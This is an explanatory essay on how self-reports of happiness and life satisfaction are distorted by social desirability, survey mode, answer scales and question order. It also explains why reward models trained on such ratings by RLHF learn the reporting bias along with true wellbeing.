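# Distortion in self-reports of happiness and satisfaction, and what it means for training AI on surveys

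## What a happiness question asks, and how answers become a training signal

Subjective wellbeing is how a person feels and how they judge their own life. Researchers usually measure it with survey questions about happiness or satisfaction, which respondents answer by picking a number or a phrase. By 2023, close to 90% of countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich states, collected life satisfaction data in national household surveys, according to the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025). Governments use the figures to follow trends and compare policies. Economists use them to put a money value on things that have no market price, such as the harm of losing a job.

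Some AI researchers now want AI systems to aim for wellbeing too. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2024) are among them, but they warn in *Positive AI* that wellbeing can't be observed directly the way clicks or viewing time can. Researchers have to ask people about it, and people may hide unhappiness, interpret the question in a way its designer didn't intend, or have their own idea of what a 7 out of 10 means. A system trained on their answers also learns from these distortions.

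### The questions

There is no single happiness question. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *From Happiness Data to Economic Conclusions*, list the exact wordings in seven large surveys that economists rely on. The main types look like this:

| Type and survey | Wording | Answers | Meant to capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction (European Social Survey) | "All things considered, how satisfied are you with your life as a whole nowadays?" | 0 to 10 | A considered judgement of one's life |
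| Happiness (US General Social Survey) | "Taken all together, how would you say things are these days" | Very happy, pretty happy, not too happy | General happiness, though users disagree about the period |
| Ladder (Gallup World Poll) | Imagine a ladder from the worst to the best possible life for you; which step are you on? | 0 to 10 | One's life against the best and worst one can imagine |
| Past-week affect (US Health and Retirement Study) | Were you happy, sad or depressed "much of the time during the past week"? | Yes or no | Feelings over a week |
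| Yesterday's affect (UK Office for National Statistics) | "Overall, how happy did you feel yesterday?", with a matching question on anxiety | 0 to 10 | Feelings over one day |

Life satisfaction is different from affect, the pleasant and unpleasant feelings of a moment or a day. The interviewer guidance in the OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) states that the life satisfaction question asks for a reflective judgement, not the respondent's current emotional state. The affect questions ask how much of yesterday a person felt happy, worried, calm or sad, each on its own scale, because someone can feel a lot of both joy and worry in the same day. Because one day is a poor guide to how a person usually feels, the OECD reserves the affect questions for surveys of at least 2,000 people, where unusual days average out.

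The plain happiness question is less clear. Benjamin and colleagues found that economists had interpreted the same General Social Survey item in incompatible ways. Gruber and Mullainathan took the answers to reflect how people expect the rest of their lives to go, while Blanchflower and Oswald took them to reflect how life is going at the moment. If economists who work with the question disagree about what it asks, respondents probably do too.

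### From question to answer

*The psychology of survey response* (Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski, 2000) sets out the standard account of how people answer surveys. Respondents have to understand the question, recall relevant information, form a judgement, match it to one of the available answers and, if the subject is sensitive, decide whether to give that answer or a different one. These steps are more a way of sorting errors than a proven mental sequence. But answering does take mental work, because people can rarely recall a ready-made opinion and, as Schwarz puts it in *Measurement*, have to form one on the spot.

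People can misunderstand a question even when they know every word in it. Schwarz and Strack (1999), in *Reports of Subjective Well-Being*, describe an experiment in which people reported both their happiness and their satisfaction with life. When two different researchers asked the questions in separate questionnaires, the answers had a correlation of 0.96, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relation and 0 means no linear relation. When one researcher asked both questions in a row, the correlation fell to 0.75, and average satisfaction was 7.4, compared with 8.2 in the other condition. Presumably people assumed that nobody would ask the same thing twice, so they took the second question to mean something else. Translation can also change a question's meaning. The OECD warns translators that a question about whether the things you do are worthwhile must not become a question about whether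 your life is worth living.

*Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* (Lucas, 2018) summarises Robinson and Clore's argument that people can remember actual episodes from yesterday, but for the more distant past they rely on general beliefs about how such times usually feel. Someone's answer about a holiday last year will therefore partly reflect what they think holidays are supposed to be like. Schwarz and Strack argue that respondents also use whatever comes to mind first and stop searching once they have enough to feel reasonably sure.

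It is less clear how people turn those memories into a judgment. They may divide life into areas and take stock of their progress in each, as Robinson and Klein (2018) describe in *What do Subjective Well-Being Judgments Mean?*, or they may take the shorter route of noticing how they feel right now. When Ross, Eyman and Kishchuck asked samples of Canadian adults how they had arrived at their answers, momentary feelings made up 41 to 53% of the reasons given and expectations about the future 22 to 40%. Past events and comparisons with other people were much less common. Relying on momentary feelings would be a problem for a question about life as a whole, but the reasons people cite may not be what determined their answers. Lucas reports that nine replications with much larger samples found effects of mood less than a tenth as large as those in the original experiments.

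Judging also requires a standard, which makes it hard to say what counts as an error. Schwarz and Strack cite a finding by Elder that older Americans tended to report higher wellbeing the more they had suffered as adolescents in the Great Depression. They may judge their lives by a lower standard, or remembering hardship may make them more content with an ordinary old age, in which case their answers are correct.

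The respondent then has to pick a number, and the list of options can influence the choice because people assume that ordinary people fall in the middle of a scale. In a German study that Schwarz describes, 37.5% of respondents reported watching more than two and a half hours of television a day when the options started at "up to 2 1/2 hours", compared with 16.2% when they ended at "more than 2 1/2 hours". Schwarz and Strack add that the second list also made people less satisfied with their leisure, apparently because their answer was near the top and made them look like heavy viewers. Wellbeing scales have no unit like hours, so respondents must decide for themselves what a 6 means, and two equally happy people may choose different numbers.

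In the last step, editing, the respondent has one number in mind but reports another. Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, concedes that the step-by-step model has neglected the motivational and social sources of error, which matter most here.

### Why people edit

Social desirability bias is the usual name for editing towards the approved answer. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the systematic gap between a person's true attitude and the answer they give when they expect someone to measure it against a social norm. The norm is whatever the respondent believes people like them ought to say. Departing from the norm and misreporting both have drawbacks, so the respondent weighs one against the other. Someone whose honest answer already matches the norm doesn't face this choice. For example, if the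 expected reply to "how are you?" is "pretty good", people who feel pretty good can meet the norm by telling the truth, but miserable people have to either misreport or depart from it.

Bursztyn and colleagues distinguish three reasons why departing from the norm has drawbacks. Their examples include drug use and benefit fraud, but each reason has an obvious counterpart for someone who is unhappy.

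An honest answer to a happiness question can bring tangible penalties. For example, an airline pilot in a bad stretch of depression may answer 8 on a staff wellbeing survey because he fears that a 3 could reach the people who decide whether he flies.

People may shape their answers around what others will think of them, even when nothing else is at stake. For example, a woman six months into her marriage might tell a friendly interviewer that she is very happy because the interviewer would otherwise wonder what had gone wrong.

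People can inflate their answers to protect their self-image, even when the survey is anonymous. A man who thinks of himself as someone who copes, and who has a healthy family and a paid-off house, may be embarrassed to type a 4 on a web form that nobody will ever connect to him, so he types a 7 to convince himself that he is doing well.

Anonymity may not remove the other two either if respondents don't believe in it, and they have some reason to doubt it. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a finding that postcode, sex and date of birth together can single out 87% of the US population.

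The review draws on studies that could measure the bias by checking each answer against a record, and some found very large gaps. In one study of Ugandan businesses, 85% of tax evaders denied evading. Happiness has no comparable record. The review gives good reason to expect people to edit their answers when the truth is embarrassing, but it doesn't estimate how much they do this when asked about life satisfaction. A person's general tendency to give socially approved answers correlates only weakly with reported wellbeing, at about 0.20, which led Schwarz and Strack to suspect that the bias depends more on the interview situation than on the respondent's character.

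### Reported wellbeing, true wellbeing and the gap

A little notation keeps these things apart:

r(x) = h(x) + b(x)

Here x is the person's situation, including the circumstances in which they answer, and r is the number they report. True wellbeing, h, is the number they would give on their own scale if they understood the question, remembered fairly and said what they thought. Reporting bias, b, is the difference between r and h that remains after random slips, such as hitting the wrong key, average out over many answers. Social desirability bias is one part of b, and misreadings and faulty memories can also contribute. Because each person has their own scale, two people with an h of 6 may not be equally happy.

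Defenders of happiness surveys point out, correctly, that reports line up with other signs of how people's lives are going. It is tempting to conclude that b must be small enough to ignore. That doesn't follow, and a made-up case shows why. Suppose the approved answer is 8 and everyone shades their report a third of the way towards it:

| True wellbeing h | Bias b | Report r |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
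| 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 |

The correlation between r and h is exactly 1, so the survey ranks everybody correctly. But it makes the worst-off look twice as well off as they are, and if a programme lifted people from 2 to 5, the survey would show a gain of two points instead of three.

Now suppose the bias depends on something other than h. Say that true wellbeing varies with a standard deviation of 2 points (a typical distance from the average), and that one person in five, happy or not, answers within earshot of a spouse and adds a point. The correlation is still about 0.98. But the overheard group will report one point more on average than everyone else, all of it b, and someone trying to raise the reported average can add a full point to a person's answer by having their spouse listen. A correlation measures how well r tracks h across a whole population as it stands. It gives very little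 information about whether r and h will move together when somebody changes one particular thing.

Comparisons between groups have the same weakness, because the difference between two groups' reports is the difference in h plus the difference in b. Schwarz notes that a gap between young and old can reflect a real difference, a difference in how they answer, or an unknown mixture of the two. In his example, a telephone question about divorce law, reading out the option "more difficult" last instead of second raised its share by a statistically insignificant 5 points among people under 55 and by 36.4 points among those aged 70 and over. Those figures shouldn't be applied to happiness, but they show that a distortion can be much larger in one group than in another.

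Another problem is that nobody can compute the correlation between r and h. Lucas, who thinks well of these measures on the whole, stresses that there is no gold standard to check them against, and that two measures can agree partly because they share a method. A man who overstates how good his life is on one questionnaire will probably do the same on the next, so his two answers match partly because both contain the same b.

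### From answers to a training signal

A training signal is the score or comparison that a learning system adjusts itself to improve. People's ratings can become one in three steps.

Suppose a company wants an assistant that leaves its users better off. It starts by having people use the assistant, or read samples of its output, and rate how good they found it. Next, engineers fit a reward model, a separate program that predicts the rating a person would give to an output in a given situation. They fit it by adjusting its internal numbers, over many examples, until its predictions are close to the real ratings. They use a reward model because people are slow and expensive, whereas the model can score millions of outputs that no person has read. Finally, the assistant produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring outputs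 more likely.

This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which van der Maden and colleagues count as one of the successes of technical work on making AI systems follow human preferences. The procedure does not refer to h. When the ratings are reports of wellbeing, a reward model that predicts them perfectly has learned h + b.

In practice the person often gives no rating and simply chooses between two outputs, A and B. The reward model then assigns each a score, s, and engineers usually fit the scores with this formula:

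probability that a person picks A = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Equal scores mean that people should pick A half the time. A one-point lead for A raises that to about 73%, and a two-point lead to about 88%. Fitting means finding the scores that make people's actual choices as likely as possible.

The company's choice of question matters as much as its training method. A question about life as a whole comes closest to h, but the answers are hard to use as a training signal because one conversation with an assistant barely changes a person's life satisfaction, while a new job or a sick parent changes it a lot. Van der Maden and colleagues also point out that wellbeing changes slowly, while AI systems go through optimisation cycles quickly.

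A rating of one session is available immediately and is clearly about that session, but it rates a service rather than the person's life. Someone can give 9 out of 10 to a pleasant chat during the worst month of her life, and 3 out of 10 to a blunt chat that got her to see a doctor.

A choice between two outputs is narrower still. It shows only which reply the person preferred at that moment, not whether either reply was good or how the person's life is going. One advantage is that politeness doesn't affect the choice if it would have raised the ratings of both replies equally, because only the difference between the scores counts. A bias toward the reply that makes the person look good still affects the choice, since it favours one of the two.

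## Experiments on who hears the answer and what precedes the question

Nobody can observe true wellbeing, but researchers can change who hears the answer. Suppose they flip a coin for each person on a list. Heads means that an interviewer visits and asks the questions aloud, and tails means that the person fills in a web form alone. The coin can't improve anyone's life, so if the visited group reports higher satisfaction, reporting bias must differ between the two conditions:

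average r (interviewer) − average r (web) = average b (interviewer) − average b (web)

True wellbeing, h, is the same on average in both groups, so it cancels out of the comparison. The one exception is that an hour with a friendly visitor could make a lonely person feel better for the afternoon, which would affect answers about current feelings but hardly those about life as a whole.

An experiment like this measures the difference between two biases, not the size of either. If people overstate their satisfaction by one point on the web and by one and a half to an interviewer, the experiment shows a difference of half a point. *Applying an extended theoretical framework for data collection mode*, a paper on health surveys, separates impression management, a conscious attempt to deceive, from self-deception, which people don't notice in themselves. Earlier studies had found that impression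 management depended on whether answers were public or anonymous, but self-deception did not. So comparing the two conditions won't reveal people who inflate their answers to protect their self-image.

### Separating who answers from how they answer

A survey's mode is how people take it, whether face to face, by telephone, on paper or on a screen. Two modes may give different averages because different people answered, which survey researchers call a selection effect. For example, web respondents tend to be younger. The averages may also differ because the same people answer differently depending on the mode. This is a measurement effect, and it is the one relevant to reporting bias.

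*Subjective well-being and social desirability* (Reisinger, 2022) addressed the problem in two ways, using three long-running surveys that economists rely on. The first used random assignment of survey mode, which gives each mode roughly the same mix of happy and unhappy people. The second followed the same people over time and compared their answers in different modes. This comparison cancels out anything fixed about a person, such as a cheerful temperament, even if nobody measured it.

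Comparing the same person's answers over time doesn't cancel out changes in that person's life. A woman who used to fill in the form herself may need an interviewer's help after a stroke, and she'll probably also be less happy than before. Random assignment avoids this problem, so it helps that Reisinger could use both methods.

People reported significantly more happiness and less depression when they couldn't answer anonymously. The gap was about as large as the one between people at the 25th and 75th percentiles of income. If a statistics office replaced interviewers with web forms in one region, reported happiness there could fall by as much as that without anyone's life getting worse.

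### Interviewers and screens

In 2018 the Generations and Gender Programme, a survey of family life in more than 20 countries, randomly assigned people in Germany, Croatia and Portugal to receive either an invitation to a web survey or a visit from an interviewer. In the Croatian and German data, people who answered on the web rated their jobs 4.9% lower and their relationships 5.0% lower than people who spoke to an interviewer. They also scored 0.69 points higher on a loneliness scale from 0 to 6.

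The invitations were assigned at random, but people could still ignore them. In Germany 23.7% of people responded on the web and 29.5% face to face, while in Croatia 49.5% responded on the web and 27.7% face to face. If unhappy people are more willing to fill in a form than to let an interviewer into their home, the web answers will be less happy on average even if everyone tells the truth.

*How do Modes of Data Collection Affect the Measurement of Demographic Key Indicators?* examines who responded in all three countries. More educated people were more likely to take part on the web, and people in rural areas face to face. But controlling for such differences left the gaps between modes nearly unchanged across 22 measures. This is only partly reassuring, because researchers can adjust for education and region, which they know for everybody, but not for unhappiness itself, the trait most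 likely to bias the comparison.

*The effects of survey mode on self-reported psychological functioning* (Zager Kocjan, Lavtar and Sočan, 2022) used a much larger sample, 9,900 people in a Slovenian health survey, but did not randomly assign them to survey modes. The researchers estimated how likely each kind of person was to answer in each mode and adjusted for it. After the adjustment, people who had spoken to an interviewer still reported greater life satisfaction, fewer symptoms of depression and better general mental health.

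Zager Kocjan and colleagues also checked whether the questionnaires worked the same way in both modes. A depression questionnaire asks about several symptoms, and the answers usually rise and fall together. If an interviewer's presence led people to deny the shameful symptoms but still admit the others, the answers would be related differently in the two modes. The researchers found no sign of this, and only the overall level of the answers differed.

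They attribute the shift mainly to social desirability bias. Their evidence makes it unlikely that people understood the questions differently when they heard them from an interviewer. But an even shift is slightly odd, because embarrassment should affect the most embarrassing items most. An even shift would also appear if the people who spoke to interviewers were better off in some way that the adjustment missed.

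The US Health and Retirement Study, which follows Americans over 50, allows a neater comparison because the same people answer in each mode. The study randomly assigned roughly half of them to telephone interviews in 2010 and the other half to face-to-face interviews, then swapped the two groups in 2012. In between, those with internet access could take a web survey that repeated some of the questions. *Estimation of Mode Effects in the Health and Retirement Study* (Cernat, Couper and Ofstedal, 2015) analysed the 3,251 people who completed all three surveys. Differences between modes therefore can't come from one mode having attracted unhappier people.

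The swap also means that getting older, or getting used to the questions, affects the telephone and face-to-face answers about equally. It doesn't balance these effects for the web answers, which all came from 2011, so the effect of a bad year could be mistaken for an effect of the web. The results also may not apply to older Americans in general, because people who have internet access and complete three surveys in a row don't represent them.

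Cernat and colleagues found that the depression scale worked differently on the web than in telephone or face-to-face interviews. Answers about exercise also differed systematically. Answers about religion didn't, although earlier research had found that people overstate how often they go to church when an interviewer asks. So even when a topic has a well-known approved answer, the survey mode doesn't reliably change what people report.

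A field experiment, *Effects of interview mode on measuring depression in younger adults*, used the same family of depression questions and randomly assigned people to fill them in themselves, answer them face to face or answer them by telephone. Those who filled them in themselves scored as more depressed than the other two groups, which didn't differ from each other.

The socially approved answer is not always the cheerful one. *How social desirability bias impacts the expression of emotions* (Oceno, 2025) examined what Americans said they felt about presidential candidates in 2012 and 2016. In both years, the American National Election Studies, a long-running voter survey, interviewed one sample in person and surveyed another online. Both Democrats and Republicans who answered online reported more anger and more fear towards the other party's candidate than those interviewed in person.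 The differences ranged from 5 to 12 percentage points after controls for age, education, income, interest in politics and other factors.

In 2012 Democrats expressed more hope and pride towards Barack Obama when they spoke to an interviewer, whereas in 2016 Republicans expressed more of both towards Donald Trump when they answered online. Oceno's explanation is that Democrats expected an interviewer to approve of enthusiasm for Obama, while Republicans expected one to disapprove of enthusiasm for Trump.

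This explanation is plausible, but it came after the results, since Oceno had predicted no mode effect on positive emotions. It would be easy to invent a similar explanation for the opposite pattern. The two samples also came from different sources. In 2012 the online sample had a response rate of 2%, and people that willing to answer political surveys may well have stronger feelings about politics. Anger at a politician is also different from unhappiness with one's own life. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that an interviewer always makes people sound more positive.

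### The telephone

The evidence so far mostly fits a simple stigma account, in which people hide unhappiness from anyone who might think less of them for it. The effect of telephone interviews is harder to explain. People might admit more unhappiness by telephone because a caller is less intimidating than an interviewer in their home. But an interviewer who visits can build trust and show identification, while a caller remains a stranger.

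Researchers haven't settled which prediction is right. Oceno argues that people disclose more as the social distance between them and the interviewer grows, whereas Cernat and colleagues expect more social desirability bias by telephone than face to face. Both cite the same 2003 work by Holbrook and colleagues in support. If the stigma account is compatible with either result, neither result is strong evidence for it.

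*Happy Talk* (Dolan and Kavetsos, 2015) compared telephone and face-to-face interviews in the UK's Annual Population Survey, using each household's first interview between April 2011 and March 2012. About 17,600 people answered by telephone and 59,000 face to face.

| Question, 0 to 10 | Telephone average | Face-to-face average | Gap | Gap after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with life | 7.80 | 7.30 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
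| Things you do are worthwhile | 8.05 | 7.60 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Happy yesterday | 7.68 | 7.22 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Anxious yesterday | 2.92 | 3.22 | −0.30 | −0.10 |

People reported higher well-being by telephone on all four questions. The adjusted gap in life satisfaction is almost as large as the gap Dolan and Kavetsos found between people with a degree and people with no qualifications, and a little over a quarter of the gap between the unemployed and the employed.

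Their study doesn't prove that the telephone caused the difference, because people weren't randomly assigned to telephone or face-to-face interviews. The first interview was normally face to face, and it seems to have taken place by telephone only where the survey office already had a number for the address. People who answered by telephone were on average almost ten years older, more often married and less than half as likely to be unemployed. Adjusting for these and other characteristics cut the gap in life satisfaction nearly in half, so it's reasonable to suspect that characteristics missing from the data account for some of the rest. The data didn't include household income, for example, and people with a listed number may lead more settled lives in ways that the data didn't capture.

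Even so, the answers look a bit like what shading would produce. If people interviewed by telephone simply tended to choose higher numbers, they should have reported more anxiety as well as more happiness, but they reported less anxiety. Their life satisfaction scores also varied less (a standard deviation of 1.80, compared with 1.99 face to face) and were less strongly related to their life circumstances. Both differences would arise if the people with the worst lives shaded their answers most, but also if the telephone group had more similar lives, which it probably did.

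Other comparisons of telephone and face-to-face interviews have had mixed results. The experiment with younger adults found no difference in depression scores. Dolan and Kavetsos mention a study of about 100 visitors to a British doctor's surgery, who answered both ways within two days, with little sign that the method affected their answers. They also mention a comparison of two large American surveys in which depression was less common in personal interviews than by telephone, the opposite of what their own result would suggest. Comparisons between interviews of either kind and forms that people fill in alone are much more consistent. Patients who were asked about their health both by telephone and by post, or both in a clinic and on paper, generally reported better health when they had to speak to someone.

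People therefore seem to react more to whether somebody hears the answer than to how near that person is.

### Reasons other than embarrassment

An interview also differs from a form in ways unrelated to shame. Someone reading a list of answers can look over all of them, while someone hearing the list has to remember them. Readers tend to favour the first options and listeners the last. *Mode Effects Between Telephone and Web Interviews in the Post-COVID-19 Questionnaire Survey* draws this lesson from the Health and Retirement Study comparison, citing Cernat and colleagues as evidence that the order of the answers affects responses to depression questions.

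The depression scale allows a partial test of whether people on the web are being more honest about feeling low or simply favour "yes" because it comes first. For three of its nine yes-or-no items, such as having a lot of energy, a "yes" is a sign of good mood. If people favour "yes", they should agree more often with both the gloomy and the cheerful items. If they are being more honest, they should agree more often with the gloomy items and less often with the cheerful ones. Cernat and colleagues chose the scale partly because it lets researchers tell these explanations apart. The total score isn't enough to do this, because a preference for "yes" raises it through six items and lowers it through three.

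Layout can affect answers even when no interviewer hears them. Understanding Society, a large UK household survey, runs experiments on a separate panel that began with 1,500 households. In *Survey Design and the Determinants of Subjective Wellbeing*, Holford and Pudney (2015) used four years of these experiments, which randomly assigned how each household would answer questions about health, income, leisure, work and life overall. Some people told an interviewer their answers in person, some did so by telephone, and some typed them into the interviewer's laptop, so that the interviewer was in the room but didn't hear the answers.

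Survey mode and question design both affected the answers, particularly among women. In a format that people filled in privately, even listing the options vertically instead of horizontally made a large difference to reported wellbeing. A researcher who compares a web form with an interview usually changes both the audience and the layout, so part of any gap may come from the layout.

*Why Do People Report Better Health by Phone Than by Mail?*, a study of American veterans, fits the embarrassment account worse than any of these. 719 veterans of the Gulf War were randomly assigned to answer either by telephone only or by post first and by telephone two weeks later. Out of 48 possible symptoms, they reported an average of five more by post. If embarrassment were the reason, veterans should have left out symptoms such as genital complaints on the telephone, but they were just as willing to mention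 embarrassing symptoms there. The symptoms they left out were mostly ones that people had marked as mild on paper. Veterans who tended to give socially approved answers reported fewer symptoms in both modes, and the gap between modes was no larger for them.

Perhaps people filling in a form consider each item and tick the minor ones, whereas on the telephone they decide that nothing is worth mentioning. Something similar could happen with wellbeing. Someone who feels a little flat most days might tick "several days" on paper but tell a caller that everything's fine, without being ashamed of anything.

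German health surveys also give mixed results. *Mode differences in a mixed-mode health interview survey among adults* compares telephone, web and paper answers from a 2012 pilot. After the researchers adjusted for who answered, depression was equally common by telephone and on the web. But people were more likely to say they "never" felt depressed when speaking to an interviewer. Poor wellbeing was also rarer by telephone than on paper, while very good wellbeing was equally common in every mode. The stigma account would predict that last result, because people who feel very good have no reason to hide it.

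A more recent comparison, *Health monitoring at the Robert Koch Institute*, found significantly more symptoms of depression and anxiety in a panel whose members fill in the questionnaire themselves than in a parallel telephone survey. The difference was largest among women and younger adults, and it was smaller for physical health. But the questionnaires also differed, so the difference can't all be attributed to the absence of an interviewer.

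According to the conference paper *Effects of Interview Mode on Self-Reported Well-Being*, interviewers raise reported wellbeing mostly in advanced economies and lower it in developing and formerly communist countries. But they raised it in Slovenia and Croatia, which were both part of communist Yugoslavia. The pattern may have exceptions, or it may have appeared because the web samples in poorer countries contained unusually well-off people and the demographic controls didn't fully adjust for this.

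### Levels and relations

Most mode effects are small. *Mode effects on survey item measurement* (2026), a systematic review, covers 90 experiments from 1967 to 2024, with 4,113 estimates across every kind of survey question. The effects were typically below 0.2 standard deviations. In the British data, life satisfaction has a standard deviation of about 1.9, so 0.2 standard deviations is just under 0.4 points on the 0 to 10 scale. The adjusted telephone gap of 0.26 points is about 0.14 standard deviations.

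Mode effects may well be larger than average for happiness questions, since the review found larger effects more often for sensitive topics and for comparisons with and without an interviewer. It also found that effects depend on the question, mode and population, so researchers can't subtract a standard number from every face-to-face answer. Tomova, Silverwood and Wright's *Mode effects database* instead lists the individual estimates, so that researchers can look up the closest match and check whether their conclusions would still hold with an effect of that size.

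Even a small effect can distort comparisons between groups that answer in different modes. Suppose answering by telephone raises a person's reported satisfaction by 0.26 points, and 60% of pensioners but only 20% of students answer by telephone. Pensioners will then seem about 0.1 points more satisfied than students even if both groups are equally satisfied.

Researchers often care less about average wellbeing than about what it varies with. They may want to know, for example, how much less satisfied unemployed people are than employed people. If an interviewer's presence raises everyone's answer by half a point, that difference stays the same. But if people shade their answers towards an approved one, the difference shrinks. In the earlier made-up example, everyone moved a third of the way towards 8, so a true difference of three points became a reported difference of two. If the stigma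 account is right, differences between people should therefore also look smaller when an interviewer is listening.

In the Croatian and German data, the relations between variables were on the whole fairly stable whether people answered on the web or face to face. Differences between men and women were about the same in both modes, but a few differences by age and education changed with the mode. People with a better balance between work and family were more satisfied with their jobs and relationships, less lonely and healthier. Of these four relations, only the one with health showed any sign of depending on the mode.

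That exception looks a lot like shading. People with a good work-life balance reported much the same health in both modes, but those with very poor balance reported far worse health on the web, about 0.74 standard deviations below average, compared with 0.07 below average face to face. The evidence is weak, because the difference met only a lenient standard of statistical significance and was one of many the researchers examined. But relations in general were slightly stronger on the web, as the stigma account predicts.

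The stability is also weaker evidence than it seems, because only 341 people in the two countries answered face to face. With so few, an interviewer could weaken a relation considerably without anyone noticing.

Larger or better-controlled studies mostly agree that the mode affects relations between variables less than it affects averages, though it does affect some relations. Holford and Pudney examined how much extra income would offset the effect of a lasting health condition on life satisfaction, and found no sign that the relative importance of health and income depended on the mode. They did find some evidence that women play down the importance of income face to face, where it was less closely related to their satisfaction with their income and their health. In Oceno's data, the link between emotions and campaign activities, such as going to a rally, was generally the same in both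 modes. Dolan and Kavetsos found that their four questions correlated with one another about equally by telephone and face to face, but that life circumstances were more strongly related to the answers face to face.

This is somewhat reassuring for an economist who uses one survey mode throughout and wants to know whether unemployed people are less satisfied than employed people. Estimating the exact size of the difference requires more care. If unemployed men inflate their answers in every mode, the results will agree across modes but all understate how much unemployment lowers satisfaction.

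### What comes before the question

An earlier question can change an answer, just as the audience can. In the experiment that Schwarz and Strack describe, asking about happiness just before satisfaction lowered average reported satisfaction by about three times the adjusted telephone gap. Embarrassment probably doesn't explain the drop.

We shouldn't expect every earlier question to have an effect that large, because those two questions sounded almost alike. Questions about commuting may remind people of a miserable train journey, but they wouldn't sound so similar to the question that follows.

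Holford and Pudney's data include a more realistic test. In one year, the survey randomly assigned people to rate their health, income, leisure and life overall either about a quarter of the way through the interview, after questions about transport, or near the very end, after questions about political parties and values. The main effects they report come from the interview mode and the design of the questions, not from this change of position. But fewer than 60 people were assigned to each face-to-face group that got the questions early, and Holford and Pudney acknowledge that comparisons between such small groups have little statistical power. A difference would also have been hard to attribute to the politics questions, because by the end of an interview people are tired and know the interviewer better.

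The order within the block may matter more, but this experiment couldn't measure its effect because everyone got the same order. People rated their health, their household income, their leisure time, and then their life overall. If people base their answers on whatever comes to mind first, as Schwarz and Strack argue, then health, income and leisure will affect the overall rating more than marriage or friendship, which they haven't been asked about. An economist who uses the answers to estimate how much income matters for life satisfaction may then get a higher estimate than one whose survey asks about life overall first. Or the estimate may be lower, if people assume that "life overall" means everything they haven't already rated.

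Mood may also influence the answer, whether it comes from an earlier question or from a bad morning. The small effect that remained in the replications Lucas reports should do little harm to averages in a large survey, because some people will be having a good day and others a bad one. The effect of question order doesn't cancel out, because everyone gets the same question beforehand, and a larger sample only makes the biased average more precise. If the questionnaire stays the same, the bias may stay roughly the same too, and comparisons between years may still be sound. But moving a question can abruptly change reported wellbeing.

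## Checks against records, observers and respondents' own admissions

Experiments that compare interviews with web forms can't show which answers are right. There is no record of people's true happiness to check against, so researchers have used substitutes: the opinions of friends and strangers, people's later behavior, the prescriptions they collect, and what they admit when asked whether they would answer a survey truthfully.

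### The case for trusting the answers

The sociologist Ruut Veenhoven has defended happiness questions for decades. In 1984 he considered two ways they might fail. People may repress their disappointment with life because they can't cope with it, or they may be aware of it and hide it from others. He thought the evidence for either was weak, and decided to assume that the questions measure happiness until someone proved otherwise.

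Andreoni, Bernheim and Jia (2024), in *Do People Report Happiness Accurately?*, are much less confident, but they list the kinds of evidence for his view. Researchers have compared reported happiness with how much people smile, how many good events they remember, how their bodies respond, and how happy they seem to friends, relatives, interviewers and psychologists. They have also compared it with social success and other things that usually go with a good life. The answers are fairly stable too, and as Robinson and Klein point out, they sometimes change after major life events, as they should if they measure something real.

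If people picked numbers at random, none of these measures would agree. But Andreoni and colleagues warn that the measures may share a bias, as two questionnaires can. A man who says in a survey that he's fine probably tells his friends the same thing and smiles when he says it.

Defenders also point out how widespread positive answers are. *Most People Are Happy* (Diener and Diener, 1996) reports that average self-reported wellbeing was above neutral in 86% of the 43 nations with representative samples. Disadvantaged groups were also above neutral on average, and methods other than self-report also suggested that most people's feelings are mainly pleasant. The later *Revisiting “Most People Are Happy”* adds that most people believe others are much less happy than they really are. That claim is partly circular, because if everyone overstates their own happiness, the lower guesses about other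 people could be more accurate.

Oswald and Wu (2010), in *Objective Confirmation of Subjective Measures of Human Well-being*, averaged life satisfaction answers from 1.3 million Americans by state. They compared the averages with an economic ranking of the states that uses no survey answers about feelings. The ranking is based on the theory of compensating differentials, which says that people will accept lower pay or higher rents to live somewhere pleasant, so wages and prices are an indirect measure of how attractive a place is. The correlation between the satisfaction averages and the ranking was 0.6.

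A correlation of 0.6 is strong for two measures with so little in common. It makes it very unlikely that the answers are meaningless, or that they only reflect how politely people talk to interviewers. But the correlation is between state averages, each based on about 26,000 people. Individual quirks cancel out in averages that large, so one person's answer may not track their own life as closely. The correlation would also be the same if people in every state overstated their satisfaction by a point.

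### What people do next

A better test of an individual's answers is whether they predict what that person does. In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Kaiser and Oswald (2022) followed tens of thousands of randomly sampled people, with roughly 700,000 observations. The data covered 34 years in Germany, 25 in the UK and 20 in Australia, according to Oxford Sparks' *Feelings 'ratings' are highly predictive of future behaviour*.

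Kaiser and Oswald found that the lower people rated their neighbourhood, partner or job, the more likely they were to leave later. Low ratings also preceded hospital visits. The ratings predicted these events even though, as Kaiser and Oswald concede to critics, happiness scores are made-up numbers on a scale that doesn't exist. Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive* gives one of the figures: people who rated their job satisfaction at 6 out of 7 had only a 10% chance of quitting. It also mentions a 2001 study in which people who rated their lives lower had a higher risk of suicide over the next 20 years.

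Kaiser and Oswald emphasise that a single rating predicted these outcomes better than a collection of socioeconomic facts about the person. The relation was also close to a straight line, so a one-point drop in the rating went with about the same change in outcomes at the top of the scale as at the bottom. This is hard to explain unless people use the numbers in a reasonably orderly way. Kaiser cautions that the results might not hold in poorer countries.

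A straight-line relation between ratings and quitting does not prove that the ratings are honest, though. In the earlier made-up example, everyone shaded their answer a third of the way towards 8. If true wellbeing had a straight-line relation with quitting, reported wellbeing would too, only steeper. Ratings can also predict behaviour for reasons other than accuracy. For example, someone who has already decided to resign may find it easier to call the job a 3.

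These studies therefore show that the answers aren't just noise, but they leave open whether the bias depends on what has happened to a person. Suppose a bereavement brings someone down to a 3 and she reports a 4, while a demotion would bring her down to 3.5 and she'd report 3.5. The survey would then wrongly rank the demotion as the worse event. Few people are recently bereaved at any one time, so mistakes like this would barely affect the overall correlation.

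### Ratings next to life stories

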